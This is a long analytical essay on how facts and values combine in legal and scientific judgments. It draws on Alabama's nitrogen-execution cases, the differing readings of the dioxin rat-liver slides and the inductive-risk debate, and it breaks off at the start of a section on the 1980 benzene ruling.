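Experts on both sides agreed that severe psychological pain continues after the gas starts until the prisoner loses consciousness. For Marks, the "key question" was how long that takes. She accepted for the sake of analysis that it typically takes two minutes and had taken four in one earlier execution. She found that a firing squad would make a prisoner unconscious in three to six seconds and that Alabama could readily arrange one.

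Boyd lost anyway. Marks reasoned that every condemned prisoner feels distress at approaching death, whatever the method, and that bullets would add physical pain. She concluded that a firing squad would not "significantly" reduce the risk, and said in a footnote that she would conclude the same even if prisoners stayed conscious under nitrogen for seven minutes.

So Boyd could have won the argument about the "key question" and still lost his case. Marks had in effect applied Stevenson's test to her own decision by considering a figure well above the one she had accepted, and the disagreement remained.

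Sotomayor reached the opposite conclusion from the same findings. She agreed that all condemned people dread their execution, but said that nitrogen adds several minutes of conscious suffocation. The state's own expert had conceded that feeling the urge to breathe while knowing that breathing will kill you is severe emotional suffering. She calculated that nitrogen could prolong the terror up to 140-fold, comparing the longest figure for nitrogen (seven minutes) with the shortest for bullets (three seconds). Comparing the shortest figure for nitrogen (two minutes) with the longest for bullets (six seconds) gives a ratio of 20.

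Even the smaller ratio is large, but Marks had not denied that nitrogen takes longer. She and Sotomayor differed over how much fear under the mask should count compared with a few seconds of pain from gunshot wounds, and comparing durations cannot settle that. They also differed over whether the panic of suffocating is a continuation of the ordinary fear of execution or something new. That looks more like a factual question, and it came up again in the next case.

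### The trial of Jeffery Lee's claim

Jeffery Lee shot two people dead while robbing an Alabama pawnshop in 1998. He chose nitrogen when Alabama first offered it in 2018, which ended his lawsuit against lethal injection. In 2025 he sued over nitrogen as well, and he later proposed a firing squad instead. Judge Marks held a three-day trial in April 2026, the first in the country on this method. In her opinion of 28 May, which opens the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Appendix to Emergency Application* (2026), she discusses at length how long a prisoner stays conscious.

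Joseph Antognini, an anaesthesiologist who testified for the state, estimated that a prisoner would lose consciousness in 60 to 75 seconds. In a demonstration of Alabama's equipment, the oxygen in the mask had fallen below 6%, barely enough to keep a person conscious, in under 25 seconds. He also cited an experiment in which three volunteers breathing nitrogen passed out within 20 seconds, along with reports on suicides and on pilots at high altitude. Marks found this helpful but doubted that the figures applied to executions. The volunteers had emptied their lungs and breathed deeply on instruction, the people who killed themselves had wanted to die, and the pilots were in thin air.

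Julie Bastarache, a lung specialist who testified for Lee, added up three stages. She allowed 33 seconds for the oxygen to leave the mask, 45 for an older man's lungs to fill with nitrogen, and 60 for the oxygen in his blood to run down, a total of 2 minutes 18 seconds. Antognini replied that the stages overlap. Bastarache also argued that four men had stayed conscious for three to seven minutes, citing witnesses' accounts that they had clenched their fists, lifted their legs or strained at the straps. Marks thought the longer times implausible. Most of the accounts came from reporters, and Antognini had testified that dying people can move like this after losing consciousness.

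Marks concluded that a prisoner remains conscious for "not significantly more than one to three minutes". She also found that he suffers severe air hunger, the worst form of breathing discomfort, which patients often compare to suffocating or drowning.

She upheld the method on these facts. She reasoned that air hunger terrifies hospital patients because they think they are dying, and that doctors try to prevent this, whereas an execution is meant to cause death. Most of the fear was therefore, in her view, an "inescapable consequence of death", a phrase from *Baze*. She compared the bodily distress to that of hanging, which often suffocated people over several minutes and which Americans had almost never challenged as unconstitutional.

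Marks's ruling on one piece of Lee's evidence is hard to class as either fact or law. Richard Schwartzstein, another lung specialist, testified that the brain can go on processing breathlessness for three to five minutes after a person appears unconscious. Without finding him wrong, Marks held that an unconscious person does not experience breathlessness "of a constitutionally relevant kind". Brain scans may help to show whether the processing happens, but not whether the Constitution should take account of it. Marks also added a footnote to her formal findings, stating that any finding of fact that is really a conclusion of law should be treated as one, and vice versa. Judges often include such a note, which is a sensible precaution when it is this unclear whether a finding is one of fact or law.

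### What the appeals court rejected

On 8 June the Eleventh Circuit reversed Marks's decision. Lee had wanted the court to accept three to seven minutes, and the state had disputed that prisoners suffer for as long as Marks said, but the judges found no clear error in any of her factual findings. They held that her findings proved a substantial risk of serious harm. "Counting to 60 or 180 seconds is not a quick exercise," they wrote, and they called that length of time "intolerable" given the suffering involved.

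The two courts therefore agreed on how long the suffering lasts, and largely on what it is like, but not on whether a state may inflict it. The Eleventh Circuit gave few reasons for its view. It cited an 1828 dictionary, quoted in *Bucklew*, that defined "cruel" as disposed to give pain "in body or mind". That definition supports counting terror as well as physical pain, but it does not set a limit on either. The judges also did not answer Marks's comparison with hanging.

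The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Emergency Application for a Stay or Vacatur of the Injunction* (2026) disputed that the appeals court had accepted the factual findings as they stood. It argued that the court contradicted one of them when it said that this suffering exceeds the usual distress of facing execution. This objection has some merit, because how frightened a prisoner would be without the gas is a factual question, and neither court tried to measure it. But Marks discussed the matter after saying that she had resolved the factual disputes. Her main reason for discounting the fear was that an execution is meant to kill, and evidence about prisoners' state of mind could neither support nor undermine that reason.

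Alabama's lawyers had a stronger complaint about a footnote in which, as they quote it, Marks "assume[d] without deciding" that air hunger is equally severe throughout. She could leave the question open because she thought the method was lawful even on that assumption. Once the appeals court had ruled that one to three minutes of severe air hunger was too much, it mattered whether the hunger was severe for all of that time or only part. Marks had also written, without qualification, that the method likely causes severe air hunger for one to three minutes, so the appeals court had some basis for its reading. Still, this supports Stevenson's remark that attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant, since nobody needed to settle the question until the appeals court rejected a level of suffering that Marks had considered lawful.

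### Who decides what counts as severe

American appeals courts overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only for "clear error". They must accept any plausible finding, even if another is equally plausible or more so, because the trial judge heard the witnesses. But they decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge.

Whether three minutes of air hunger amounts to severe pain beyond death itself is what lawyers call a mixed question of fact and law. The facts and the legal standard are settled, and the dispute is about whether the facts meet the standard. An appeals court still has to choose how closely to review the answer. The Eleventh Circuit followed earlier rulings that treat it as a question of law, and Lee won this stage as a result. If the judges had treated it as a question of fact, they would probably have had to uphold Marks's decision, which was at least plausible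 and close to what other courts had said about nitrogen.

The same issue arises in asylum law. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, the Supreme Court considered whether appeals courts must defer to immigration authorities who accept an applicant's account but conclude that what happened does not amount to "persecution". If courts must defer, an applicant who proves every threat can still lose because the authorities' view of how serious the threats were is reasonable, even if the judges would have disagreed had they decided the question themselves.

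Prisoners who lose on the facts at trial have much less chance on appeal. In 2024, the Eleventh Circuit ruled against another Alabama prisoner, Carey Grayson, after the trial judge believed a state expert who said that nitrogen causes unconsciousness within 10 to 40 seconds. The appeals court did not say how it would have ruled if the judge's findings had been different. Law360's *11th Circ. Lets Lethal Injection Continue Despite Pain Claims* reports a similar defeat for a prisoner named Nance, who challenged lethal injection. The trial court had found the prison's medical expert more credible, and the appeals court let that finding stand.

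The appeals court in Lee's case deferred to the trial judge on the number of minutes but did the weighing itself, whereas English courts in planning cases leave the weighing to the planning authority.

### What happened to Lee

The appeals court sent the case back so that Marks could consider the firing squad. On 9 June she found that a firing squad would be painless and practical. She also found that Alabama had "failed to articulate a legitimate penological reason" for refusing to use one, as quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Alabama federal judges block state from using nitrogen gas*. The state had objected that a firing squad would need five skilled and willing marksmen, while a nitrogen execution needs only one official. A dissenting appeals judge later added that 4 of the 49 firing-squad executions in Utah and South Carolina since 1860 had gone wrong.

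Marks permanently barred Alabama from executing Lee with nitrogen. She noted that the state could still use lethal injection or the electric chair, and predicted that prisoners would challenge any method "no matter how humane" (Chandler, 2026, *Judge bars Alabama nitrogen gas execution, says method is unconstitutionally cruel*).

Alabama appealed at once. On 10 June a divided appeals court refused to suspend the bar, relying on the trial judge's finding that a firing squad is painless, so deference to the judge now helped Lee. The Supreme Court also refused the next day. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court, rarely sympathetic in death penalty cases, finds a few* reports that the Court gave no reasons and that Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch dissented. The order therefore kept the bar in place for Lee but gives other courts no guidance on whether three minutes is too long.

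On 12 June the state asked for a new execution date, this time with lethal injection. *Alabama carries out execution of Jeffery Lee for 1998 double murder* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Lee challenged the change of method and asked for clemency, both without success, and that Alabama executed him on 17 September. Although he had persuaded the courts that nitrogen was cruel and that a firing squad was better, he died by lethal injection, the method he had first sued to avoid. Eight other challenges to nitrogen were still before the trial court in June, with a trial set for June 2027.

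### Whether the test helps

The best argument for the test is that it limits how judges can apply the vague word "cruel". Sotomayor began her dissent by telling readers to start a stopwatch and imagine suffocating until it reached four minutes. A judge who relied only on her reaction to this powerful passage could not say how she would judge a method that took forty seconds, or one that hurt more and frightened less. Under the test, both sides also had to produce evidence that could count against them. Alabama had promoted nitrogen as painless and said it would cause unconsciousness within seconds, but even when Marks ruled for the state, she found up to about three minutes of severe air hunger. Lee's lawyers failed to establish seven minutes.

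The Alabama Attorney General's Office accepted the test but said that the courts had let the outcome depend on which experts a prisoner hired. In Boyd's case, it pointed out, Marks had found that nitrogen caused no physical pain and that a firing squad did. Eight months later, after the same gunshot expert, James Williams, changed his testimony, she found that a firing squad was painless. The office quoted Justice Alito's warning in *Baze* that "an expert or two" can't dictate policy on the death penalty. It argued that officials who rely on a method courts have just approved are not acting barbarously, and that judges should wait for a scientific consensus before calling the method cruel.

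The reversal over the firing squad is embarrassing. It is hard to believe that the meaning of the Constitution depends on one doctor changing their mind. But some of the evidence about nitrogen had improved for better reasons. Marks accepted that autopsies of four prisoners showed their lungs had suddenly filled with fluid, a sign of extreme distress, whereas the judge in Grayson's case had rejected a prediction that this would happen. Requiring judges to wait for consensus would also let a state keep using a new method when the least is known about it.

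Alabama also made an argument that did not depend on experts. Its lawyers said that hanging, electrocution and cyanide gas all carry worse risks and that courts have long accepted them, so nitrogen must be constitutional too. This is a serious argument about precedent, but it assumes that what courts have long accepted is not cruel. Someone could agree with every fact in it and conclude that hanging was cruel as well. News From The States' *Appeals court upholds ruling declaring Alabama's nitrogen gas executions unconstitutional* reports that the attorney general's office also argued that if anxiety and emotional discomfort make nitrogen unconstitutional, every other method must be unconstitutional too. That would follow if Lee had complained only of the dread that all condemned prisoners feel, but the appeals court had based its ruling on what the gas adds to that dread.

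The main objection to the test is that it places a heavy factual burden on people whose complaint is moral. Lee was essentially objecting that it is wrong to suffocate a man while he is awake. To have this heard, he needed two lung specialists and an expert on gunshot wounds, and he had to propose that Alabama shoot him and show that it could find people to do it. Sotomayor called this kind of comparison "macabre" and suggested that the doctrine behind it may be unsound. A prisoner who believes that every execution is cruel can't meet the test, because the Supreme Court leaves capital punishment itself to voters and legislators.

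The test could lead to recasting if a judge measured the minutes and treated the number as the answer. But Boyd lost because of the weight the judge gave his facts, even though she accepted enough of them to make his case strong. If she had said at the start that even seven minutes would be acceptable, his lawyers could have spent the two days arguing about that.

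## Rat livers and dioxin: how values enter a finding of risk

In the nitrogen cases, judges heard evidence about how long a prisoner suffers and then decided how much that suffering mattered. Values can also enter earlier, while scientists are still producing the facts. Scientists who accept or reject a hypothesis on incomplete evidence may be wrong, a danger called inductive risk. Wrongly accepting the hypothesis may do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it, or far less. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) illustrates the problem with slides of rat liver.

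### Three readings of the same slides

Dioxins are toxic chemicals that form when people burn waste or bleach paper pulp with chlorine. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term study of whether the most toxic dioxin causes cancer. They dosed rats for two years, close to a rat's natural lifespan, then killed the animals and mounted tissue from their organs on slides. The females' livers drew the most attention. Regulators relied heavily on this study when setting limits for dioxin in the environment.

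Pathologists have read the female liver slides at least three times. Kociba's team published its counts in 1978. Robert Squire read the slides again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990 a contractor assembled seven pathologists to read them at the request of the paper industry. Nobody repeated the experiment. These are the numbers of rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant, that Douglas gives for each reading:

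| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control group) | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 50 (68%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The readers agreed that rats on the two higher doses had many more tumours than the controls, and that rats on the lowest dose had no more than the controls. But at 10 nanograms, Squire counted three times as many rats with tumours as the 1990 panel did. At the highest dose, Kociba's team found malignant tumours in 11 rats, and the panel found them in four.

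In the mid-1980s pathologists adopted a new system for classifying liver abnormalities, which was supposed to make slides easier to read. The 1990 panel used it and still could not agree on many slides, so its members voted. Two of the people involved later wrote that the panel reached "consensus" whenever four of the seven agreed. Douglas points out that this is a simple majority, and takes the vote as evidence that experts still need a good deal of judgment to read a slide. Maine relaxed its water-quality standards after the 1990 reading lowered the estimate of dioxin's danger.

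The usual protection against bias is to hide from the pathologists which rats received which dose. A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide a tumour will then do so for the controls too, and the difference between the groups will stay roughly the same, provided that doubtful slides are equally common in each. Here they were not equally common, and pathologists could recognise slides from heavily dosed rats because the two higher doses had visibly poisoned the liver. In the 1990 reading, signs of poisoning appeared in eight of the nine livers with tumours at 10 nanograms and in all 18 at 100 nanograms.

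According to Douglas, most of the doubtful slides also came from those groups. The counts are consistent with this, since the lowest and highest readings differed by 16 percentage points in the tumour rate among the controls and by 36 points at 10 nanograms. A pathologist who leaned one way on doubtful slides could foresee whether dioxin would look more or less dangerous.

The new classification may explain much of the drop in 1990, and Douglas doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, so it would be unfair to conclude that the pathologists were serving whoever paid them. But even honest pathologists had to decide how to classify the doubtful slides.

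### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, had already argued that scientists cannot avoid such choices. People had long pointed out that scientists choose their topics because they care about them, and that scientists have biases like everybody else. Rudner, an American philosopher, thought these points too weak. A critic can reply that choosing a topic happens before the science begins and that bias is a fault which good scientists try to correct. Rudner's own argument concerns something that scientists do even when they work perfectly:

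1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Suppose one scientist is testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and another is testing whether a batch of belt buckles is defective. We would want the first to be much surer before passing the drug than the second before passing the buckles, although both draw the same kind of inference from a sample. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been, before testing the first atomic bomb, that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

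The philosopher Carl Hempel named the problem "inductive risk" in 1965. He listed four outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. Hempel argued that we can't judge a rule for accepting hypotheses without first saying how good or bad each outcome would be. He also insisted that values affect only how much evidence we should ask for before we treat a hypothesis as true, not whether it is true.

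### How the costs of error set a threshold

A small calculation makes step 4 exact. Suppose that a regulator must decide whether to restrict a chemical, and that p is the probability that it is harmful at the levels people encounter. If she restricts a harmless chemical, she imposes a cost of needless regulation, C_O (O for overregulation). If she leaves a harmful one alone, people suffer a missed harm, C_U (U for underregulation). Count the cost of a correct decision as zero. Then:

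expected cost of regulating = (1 − p) × C_O

expected cost of not regulating = p × C_U

She should regulate when the second is larger:

p × C_U > (1 − p) × C_O

Adding p × C_O to both sides gives p × (C_O + C_U) > C_O, and therefore:

**regulate when p > C_O / (C_O + C_U)**

The right-hand side is the threshold that the evidence has to pass, and it contains only costs. Here are two regulators who both put the probability of harm at 0.3:

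| | Needless regulation costs 1, missed harm costs 9 | Needless regulation costs 4, missed harm costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1/10 = 0.1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Expected cost of regulating | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Expected cost of not regulating | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Decision | Regulate | Don't regulate |

The regulators agree on the only fact in the calculation and still reach opposite decisions, so by Stevenson's test their dispute is about values. But regulators seldom publish how they weighed the consequences. If one says the chemical "poses a significant risk" and the other says it "poses no significant risk", they will seem to disagree about chemistry.

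### Where the choices arise in the dioxin study

Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists run inductive risks well before that, when they choose a method, record data and interpret results.

Choosing a method includes choosing a significance level. Some undosed rats get liver tumours, so toxicologists attribute a higher rate in dosed rats to the chemical only if a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. They usually take "rarely" to mean less than 5% of the time. A stricter level makes them less likely to judge a harmless dose harmful (a false positive) but more likely to miss a harmful one (a false negative).

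In the 1990 reading, for example, the excess of tumours at 10 nanograms is statistically significant at the 1% level but not at 0.1%. A toxicologist who insisted on 0.1% would have raised the highest dose with no detected effect from 1 nanogram to 10. Laboratories usually space doses tenfold apart, so a single false negative can make the supposedly safe dose ten times too high.

Scientists can reduce both kinds of error at once only by running a better study, usually a larger one. In the 1990s a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

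Pathologists face the same choice with each doubtful slide when they record the data. If they call all of these slides harmless, they will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers. Calling them all cancerous will miss few, but may burden industry with unnecessary rules.

The largest choice came when scientists interpreted the results. Rats that received 1 nanogram a day had no more tumours than the controls. This could mean that dioxin has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. Toxicologists have traditionally assumed that every poison has one, following the Renaissance physician Paracelsus, who taught that the dose makes the poison. But scientists who studied radiation concluded in the 1960s that a single particle can damage a cell and start a tumour, so a smaller dose lowers the risk of cancer but does not remove it. American regulators apply this no-threshold model to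 chemicals that damage DNA.

Dioxin fits neither tradition neatly. It seems to make existing cancerous cells grow rather than create them. Those who favour a threshold point to the poisoned livers. If dioxin kills liver cells and tumours arise as the liver rapidly replaces them, then a dose too small to poison the liver should cause no tumours there. Their opponents reply that the poisoning may accompany the tumours without causing them, and that dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs.

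Opponents of the threshold also say that the study was too small to reveal one. If 1 nanogram a day raised the tumour rate from 10% to 11%, the expected number of rats with tumours in a group of 50 would rise from 5 to 5.5, and chance will often move the count by two or more. The dosed group would have needed about a dozen rats with tumours for the difference from Kociba's controls to be significant. Even if undosed rats never had liver tumours, a dose that gave them to 1% of rats would leave a group of 50 with none about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%, a laboratory would need roughly 15,000 rats in each group.

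A rise of one percentage point would be serious in people, since it would mean 10,000 extra cases in every million. We would expect the result at 1 nanogram whether dioxin has a threshold or has none and poses a small risk at that dose.

Governments had to choose anyway. Douglas reports that countries which assumed a threshold allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Assuming a threshold that doesn't exist leaves people with too little protection, while overlooking a real one makes the limits needlessly strict. In Douglas's view, scientists choosing between the models should consider which mistake would be worse.

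### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

The American philosopher Jeffrey (1956) attacked the first step of Rudner's argument in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. We might be confident enough in it to inoculate pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so the scientist can't know how bad a mistake would be. This is even harder to judge for a general scientific law, because people will rely on it in many decisions where mistakes have different consequences. If she reports only the probability, each user can weigh the consequences of a mistake in their own case. In the formula, scientists would supply p and somebody else would supply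 C_O and C_U.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas develops the point into a regress. An estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and someone must judge whether it is good enough.

The regress is less damaging than it sounds. In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) answers that we can fold uncertainty about a probability into the probability itself. If I think the chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, I can act on 0.3. People can also have degrees of confidence without first accepting a theory about how confident they are, as when someone takes an umbrella because it looks a bit like rain.

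Douglas has a better reply, which is that calculating the probability already depends on earlier decisions. A toxicologist who calculates it from the number of rats with tumours relies on pathologists who have already decided which slides to count. Jeffrey's supporters could ask the pathologists to report probabilities too, and a panel of seven could at least publish its votes on each slide. That would help, but scientists often don't know how unreliable their data are. Researchers who study cancer in people, for instance, rely on death certificates, which are known to be inaccurate for some rare cancers, though nobody knows exactly how inaccurate.

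Advisers also have to put their findings in a form that an official can use. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientific advisers, arguing partly that they cannot always choose how to communicate their results. If an agency wants to know whether a risk is "low", "medium" or "high", its adviser must decide which category a probability of 0.3 belongs in, and the consequences of error bear on that decision.

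### Believing without acting

Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that accepting a hypothesis commits them to acting on it. In a 1962 paper he argued that deciding what to believe differs from deciding what to do, and that only the second requires us to weigh practical consequences. A scientist who wants only the truth must still choose a significance level, but Levi thought this choice reflects how cautious she is in pursuing the truth. If the evidence falls short, she suspends judgment rather than concluding that the chemical is safe.

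This is good advice about the lowest dose in Kociba's study. A toxicologist who writes "we don't know whether 1 nanogram causes cancer" claims much less than one who writes "1 nanogram is safe", and the rat counts support only the first statement. Scientific caution also doesn't always favour industry. Manufacturers benefit when scientists demand strong evidence before calling a chemical harmful, but they have to wait when scientists demand equally strong evidence that a new drug works.

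But an agency that suspends judgment about a chemical still has to decide whether it stays on the market. If officials allow every chemical that scientists have not shown to be harmful, a toxicologist who suspends judgment knows that she is in practice letting the chemical through. Hicks (2017), in *Inductive Risk and Regulatory Toxicology*, adds that regulatory scientists seek the truth about chemicals largely because regulators need it, so we can't neatly separate their interest in the truth from its use. Levi can answer that the agency is then at fault for treating suspended judgment as a finding of safety. That seems right, but a scientist who can foresee how officials will read her report still has some responsibility for how she writes it.

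### Hedging the claim

The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed in 2013 that scientists should hedge. They can use several models, report ranges instead of single figures, and qualify their claims until hardly any risk of error remains. For instance, a toxicologist could report that between 18% and 54% of the rats on 10 nanograms had liver tumours, depending on who read the slides, a claim none of the slide readers would dispute.

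Hicks tests this proposal on a dispute over a quick laboratory method that the EPA adopted in 2015 to find chemicals that act like oestrogen. Government scientists tried the method on 55 chemicals that earlier studies had shown to be active. It detected 38, missed 6 and gave the other 11 low but nonzero scores, so the share it missed depends on how those 11 are counted.

| Treatment of the 11 low scores | Calculation | Share missed |
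|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6 of 44 | 13.6% |
| Count them as detected | 6 of 55 | 10.9% |
| Count them as missed | 17 of 55 | 30.9% |

The government scientists reported 10.9%. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the figure was 30.9% and that this was too high. The two sides disagreed about how much hormonal activity is enough to worry about, not about any chemical's score, so more precise scores wouldn't have settled the matter.

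Betz would have had the scientists publish all three figures. They did publish several calculations, both with and without the low scores. But they left out the one that gave 30.9% because it had not occurred to them that anyone would count the low scores as misses. Scientists can't hedge against an interpretation they haven't thought of. Hicks adds that they must decide which alternatives are reasonable and how many to work through, and that each further analysis delays a rule that might protect people. So hedging still requires some value judgments, although it informs readers much better than a single figure would.

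### MacGillivray's defence of separation

American regulators have tried to keep the science of risk separate from policy, and MacGillivray thinks the aim is sound. In his view, philosophers have misunderstood what risk assessors do. Rudner and Douglas write as if assessors announced that a chemical is harmful or harmless and an official then regulated it or left it alone. That picture once had some basis, because an American statute, the Delaney Clause, treated every food additive that causes cancer as unsafe at any dose. The clause became unworkable as chemists found more and more carcinogens in ordinary food, some far weaker than others. Regulators now mostly want to know how large a risk is and what each possible response would achieve.

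MacGillivray therefore argues that assessors should aim only to describe the world correctly. They should vary their assumptions, report how much the results change, and pass everything on to a separate analysis in which officials state their values openly. In the dioxin case, an assessor could combine each of the three slide readings with each of the two dose models and report all six estimates. An official could then see that the choice of dose model greatly affects the estimate and decide which mistake would be worse.

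He has other reasons for keeping the consequences of error out of the assessment. Nobody elected the scientists, and their training gives them no special insight into how much a community should pay to avoid a cancer. They also can't know how much harm a mistake would do until they know how officials might respond. Overestimating the risk of a flood does little harm if officials only improve the evacuation plan, but a lot if they resettle a town. He complains that philosophers describe overregulation as if it hurt only industry. It may also lower incomes, which affects people's health, and it uses up public money that could have saved lives elsewhere, so C_O in the formula may be larger than environmentalists suppose.

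*Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright 2019) replies that formal methods can't remove the problem because the people applying them must choose which models to include, which data to trust and when to stop looking. The paper traces these choices to a conflict between two aims that MacGillivray himself sets for assessors, to be informative and to be reliable. An assessor who wants to be informative will say more and hedge less, and one who is afraid of error will do the opposite. No formula determines the right balance, which depends partly on what would happen if the assessor were wrong.

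They answer the complaint about democracy by arguing that scientists need not use their own values, but could follow the priorities a legislature has given their agency or consult the people a decision will affect. They concede that philosophers have often relied on too simple a picture of regulation, but deny that complexity excuses scientists from considering the consequences they can foresee. They compare this to informed consent, which researchers are still expected to seek from the subjects of an experiment even when it is hard to obtain.

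Hicks and colleagues are right that some choices remain, and MacGillivray nearly admits this when he writes that analysts can rarely describe every source of uncertainty formally. His proposal would still change a great deal. The choice of dose model accounted for a hundredfold difference in national limits, and officials who received all six estimates could make that choice in public. Scientists would then be left with smaller judgments, such as what to do with a doubtful slide, although the dispute over the 11 chemicals shows that a small choice can nearly triple an error rate.

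### Weighing errors and wishful thinking

Douglas writes that values can only help to decide how much evidence we need and can't take the place of evidence. In her view, allowing values into science therefore doesn't permit a company's toxicologist to find dioxin safe on the grounds that safety would be profitable. Douglas also accepts Hume's rule that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is", and she regards evidence and values as different things even though scientists need both.

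She distinguishes two roles that values can play. In a direct role, a value is itself the reason for a choice, as when a researcher refuses to experiment on people without their consent. This role is legitimate when scientists choose topics or rule out unethical methods, but not when they decide what their results are. There, values may play only an indirect role, helping scientists weigh the consequences of being wrong. In terms of the formula, a toxicologist who dreads a missed harm may ask for a lower threshold, but may not raise p for that reason. If better evidence brings p close to zero, the indirect role shrinks to almost nothing, whereas a wishful thinker's values will influence the result as much as before.

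Hicks accepts most of Douglas's argument but doubts that the line is always so clear. If scientists choose a way of calculating an error rate because it will protect public health, then protecting public health looks like their direct reason for choosing it.

A pathologist who calls doubtful slides tumours to be safe is weighing errors, as Douglas allows, but her decision changes the count that toxicologists use to estimate p. Suppose a toxicologist then chooses the no-threshold model, also to be safe, and a regulator who knows nothing of these decisions applies a low threshold for the same reason. They have counted the same concern three times, and the limit may end up far stricter than any of them would have chosen. The same can happen in the other direction if all three are worried about the cost to industry.

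This is a good reason to postpone the weighing for as long as possible, as Jeffrey and MacGillivray recommend. When scientists can't postpone it, they can at least tell the next person which way they leaned. Douglas also wants them to be open about such choices, so that people can tell disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about which mistakes to avoid.

### Contesting a finding of "no significant risk"

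Suppose a woman eats fish from a river below a paper mill. Her state's environmental agency proposes to let the mill discharge more dioxin, and tells her that scientists have found "no significant risk" at the expected dose. She has no laboratory to check this finding, and no reason to think that anyone miscounted the rats in the studies behind it.

She can still object that "significant" may mean only that a difference passed a statistical test, and that a study can miss a difference that matters a great deal. Kociba's original counts at the lowest dose are compatible with a true rise of about four percentage points in the tumour rate. With groups of that size, the usual test would miss even a doubling of the rate from 10% to 20% about half the time or more. The agency has therefore limited false alarms to one time in 20 while accepting a much greater chance of missing a real harm. She can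 ask why it chose that balance, and whether it would have chosen the same one if its own staff ate the fish.

If the agency gives her a probability, she can be more precise. Suppose it concedes a 0.3 chance that the discharge is harmful and still declines to act. Its threshold for acting must then be at least 0.3, which by the formula means it has treated a missed harm as at most 2.3 times as bad as a needless restriction (0.7 divided by 0.3). Officials may never have thought of it in those terms. She can argue that cancer in the families along the river is much more than 2.3 times as bad as paying for cleaner equipment, without disputing any observation. If the agency answers by repeating the tumour counts, it is treating her objection to its values as a dispute about the facts.

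Her argument doesn't show that the fish are dangerous, and it becomes weaker as the evidence of safety improves. If the probability of harm were 0.001, she would have to hold that a missed harm is at least 999 times as bad as a needless restriction. The mill can also use the argument. If the agency had assumed that dioxin has no threshold and found the risk significant, the mill could accept the same rat counts and object that the agency had given too little weight to the jobs that a mistaken restriction would eliminate.

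## Benzene and the American attempt to keep risk science apart from policy

In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that American regulators must find a "significant risk" before they limit a toxic chemical at work. The case concerned benzene, a chemical in motor fuel that companies also use to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. Both sides accepted that workers who breathe a lot of benzene are more likely to get leukaemia, but they disagreed about workers who breathe only a little.

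### Cutting the limit from 10 to 1

In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm). In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) reviewed the agency's reasons and found hardly any evidence about exposures as low as 10 ppm.

Most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed far more benzene. But in a Dow Chemical study, three of 594 workers had died of leukaemia, against an expected 0.2 deaths, and those three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. The researchers declined to attribute the deaths to benzene, because the three had probably handled other suspect chemicals and no workers with much higher exposures had died of leukaemia.

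OSHA assumed that no level of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and then set the lowest limit that companies could meet without ruining their industry. It applied this policy to benzene without claiming to have proved that the existing limit of 10 ppm was dangerous. When it proposed a limit of 1 ppm, it therefore asked for comments on whether that was achievable, but not on whether 10 ppm was harmful.

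OSHA estimated that companies would spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on running costs in the first year and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The initial cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber factories to $82,000 in refineries that produced benzene. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among some 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate. It said nobody could calculate the benefits precisely, but they were "likely to be appreciable". Industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the new limit.

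### What the Supreme Court asked for

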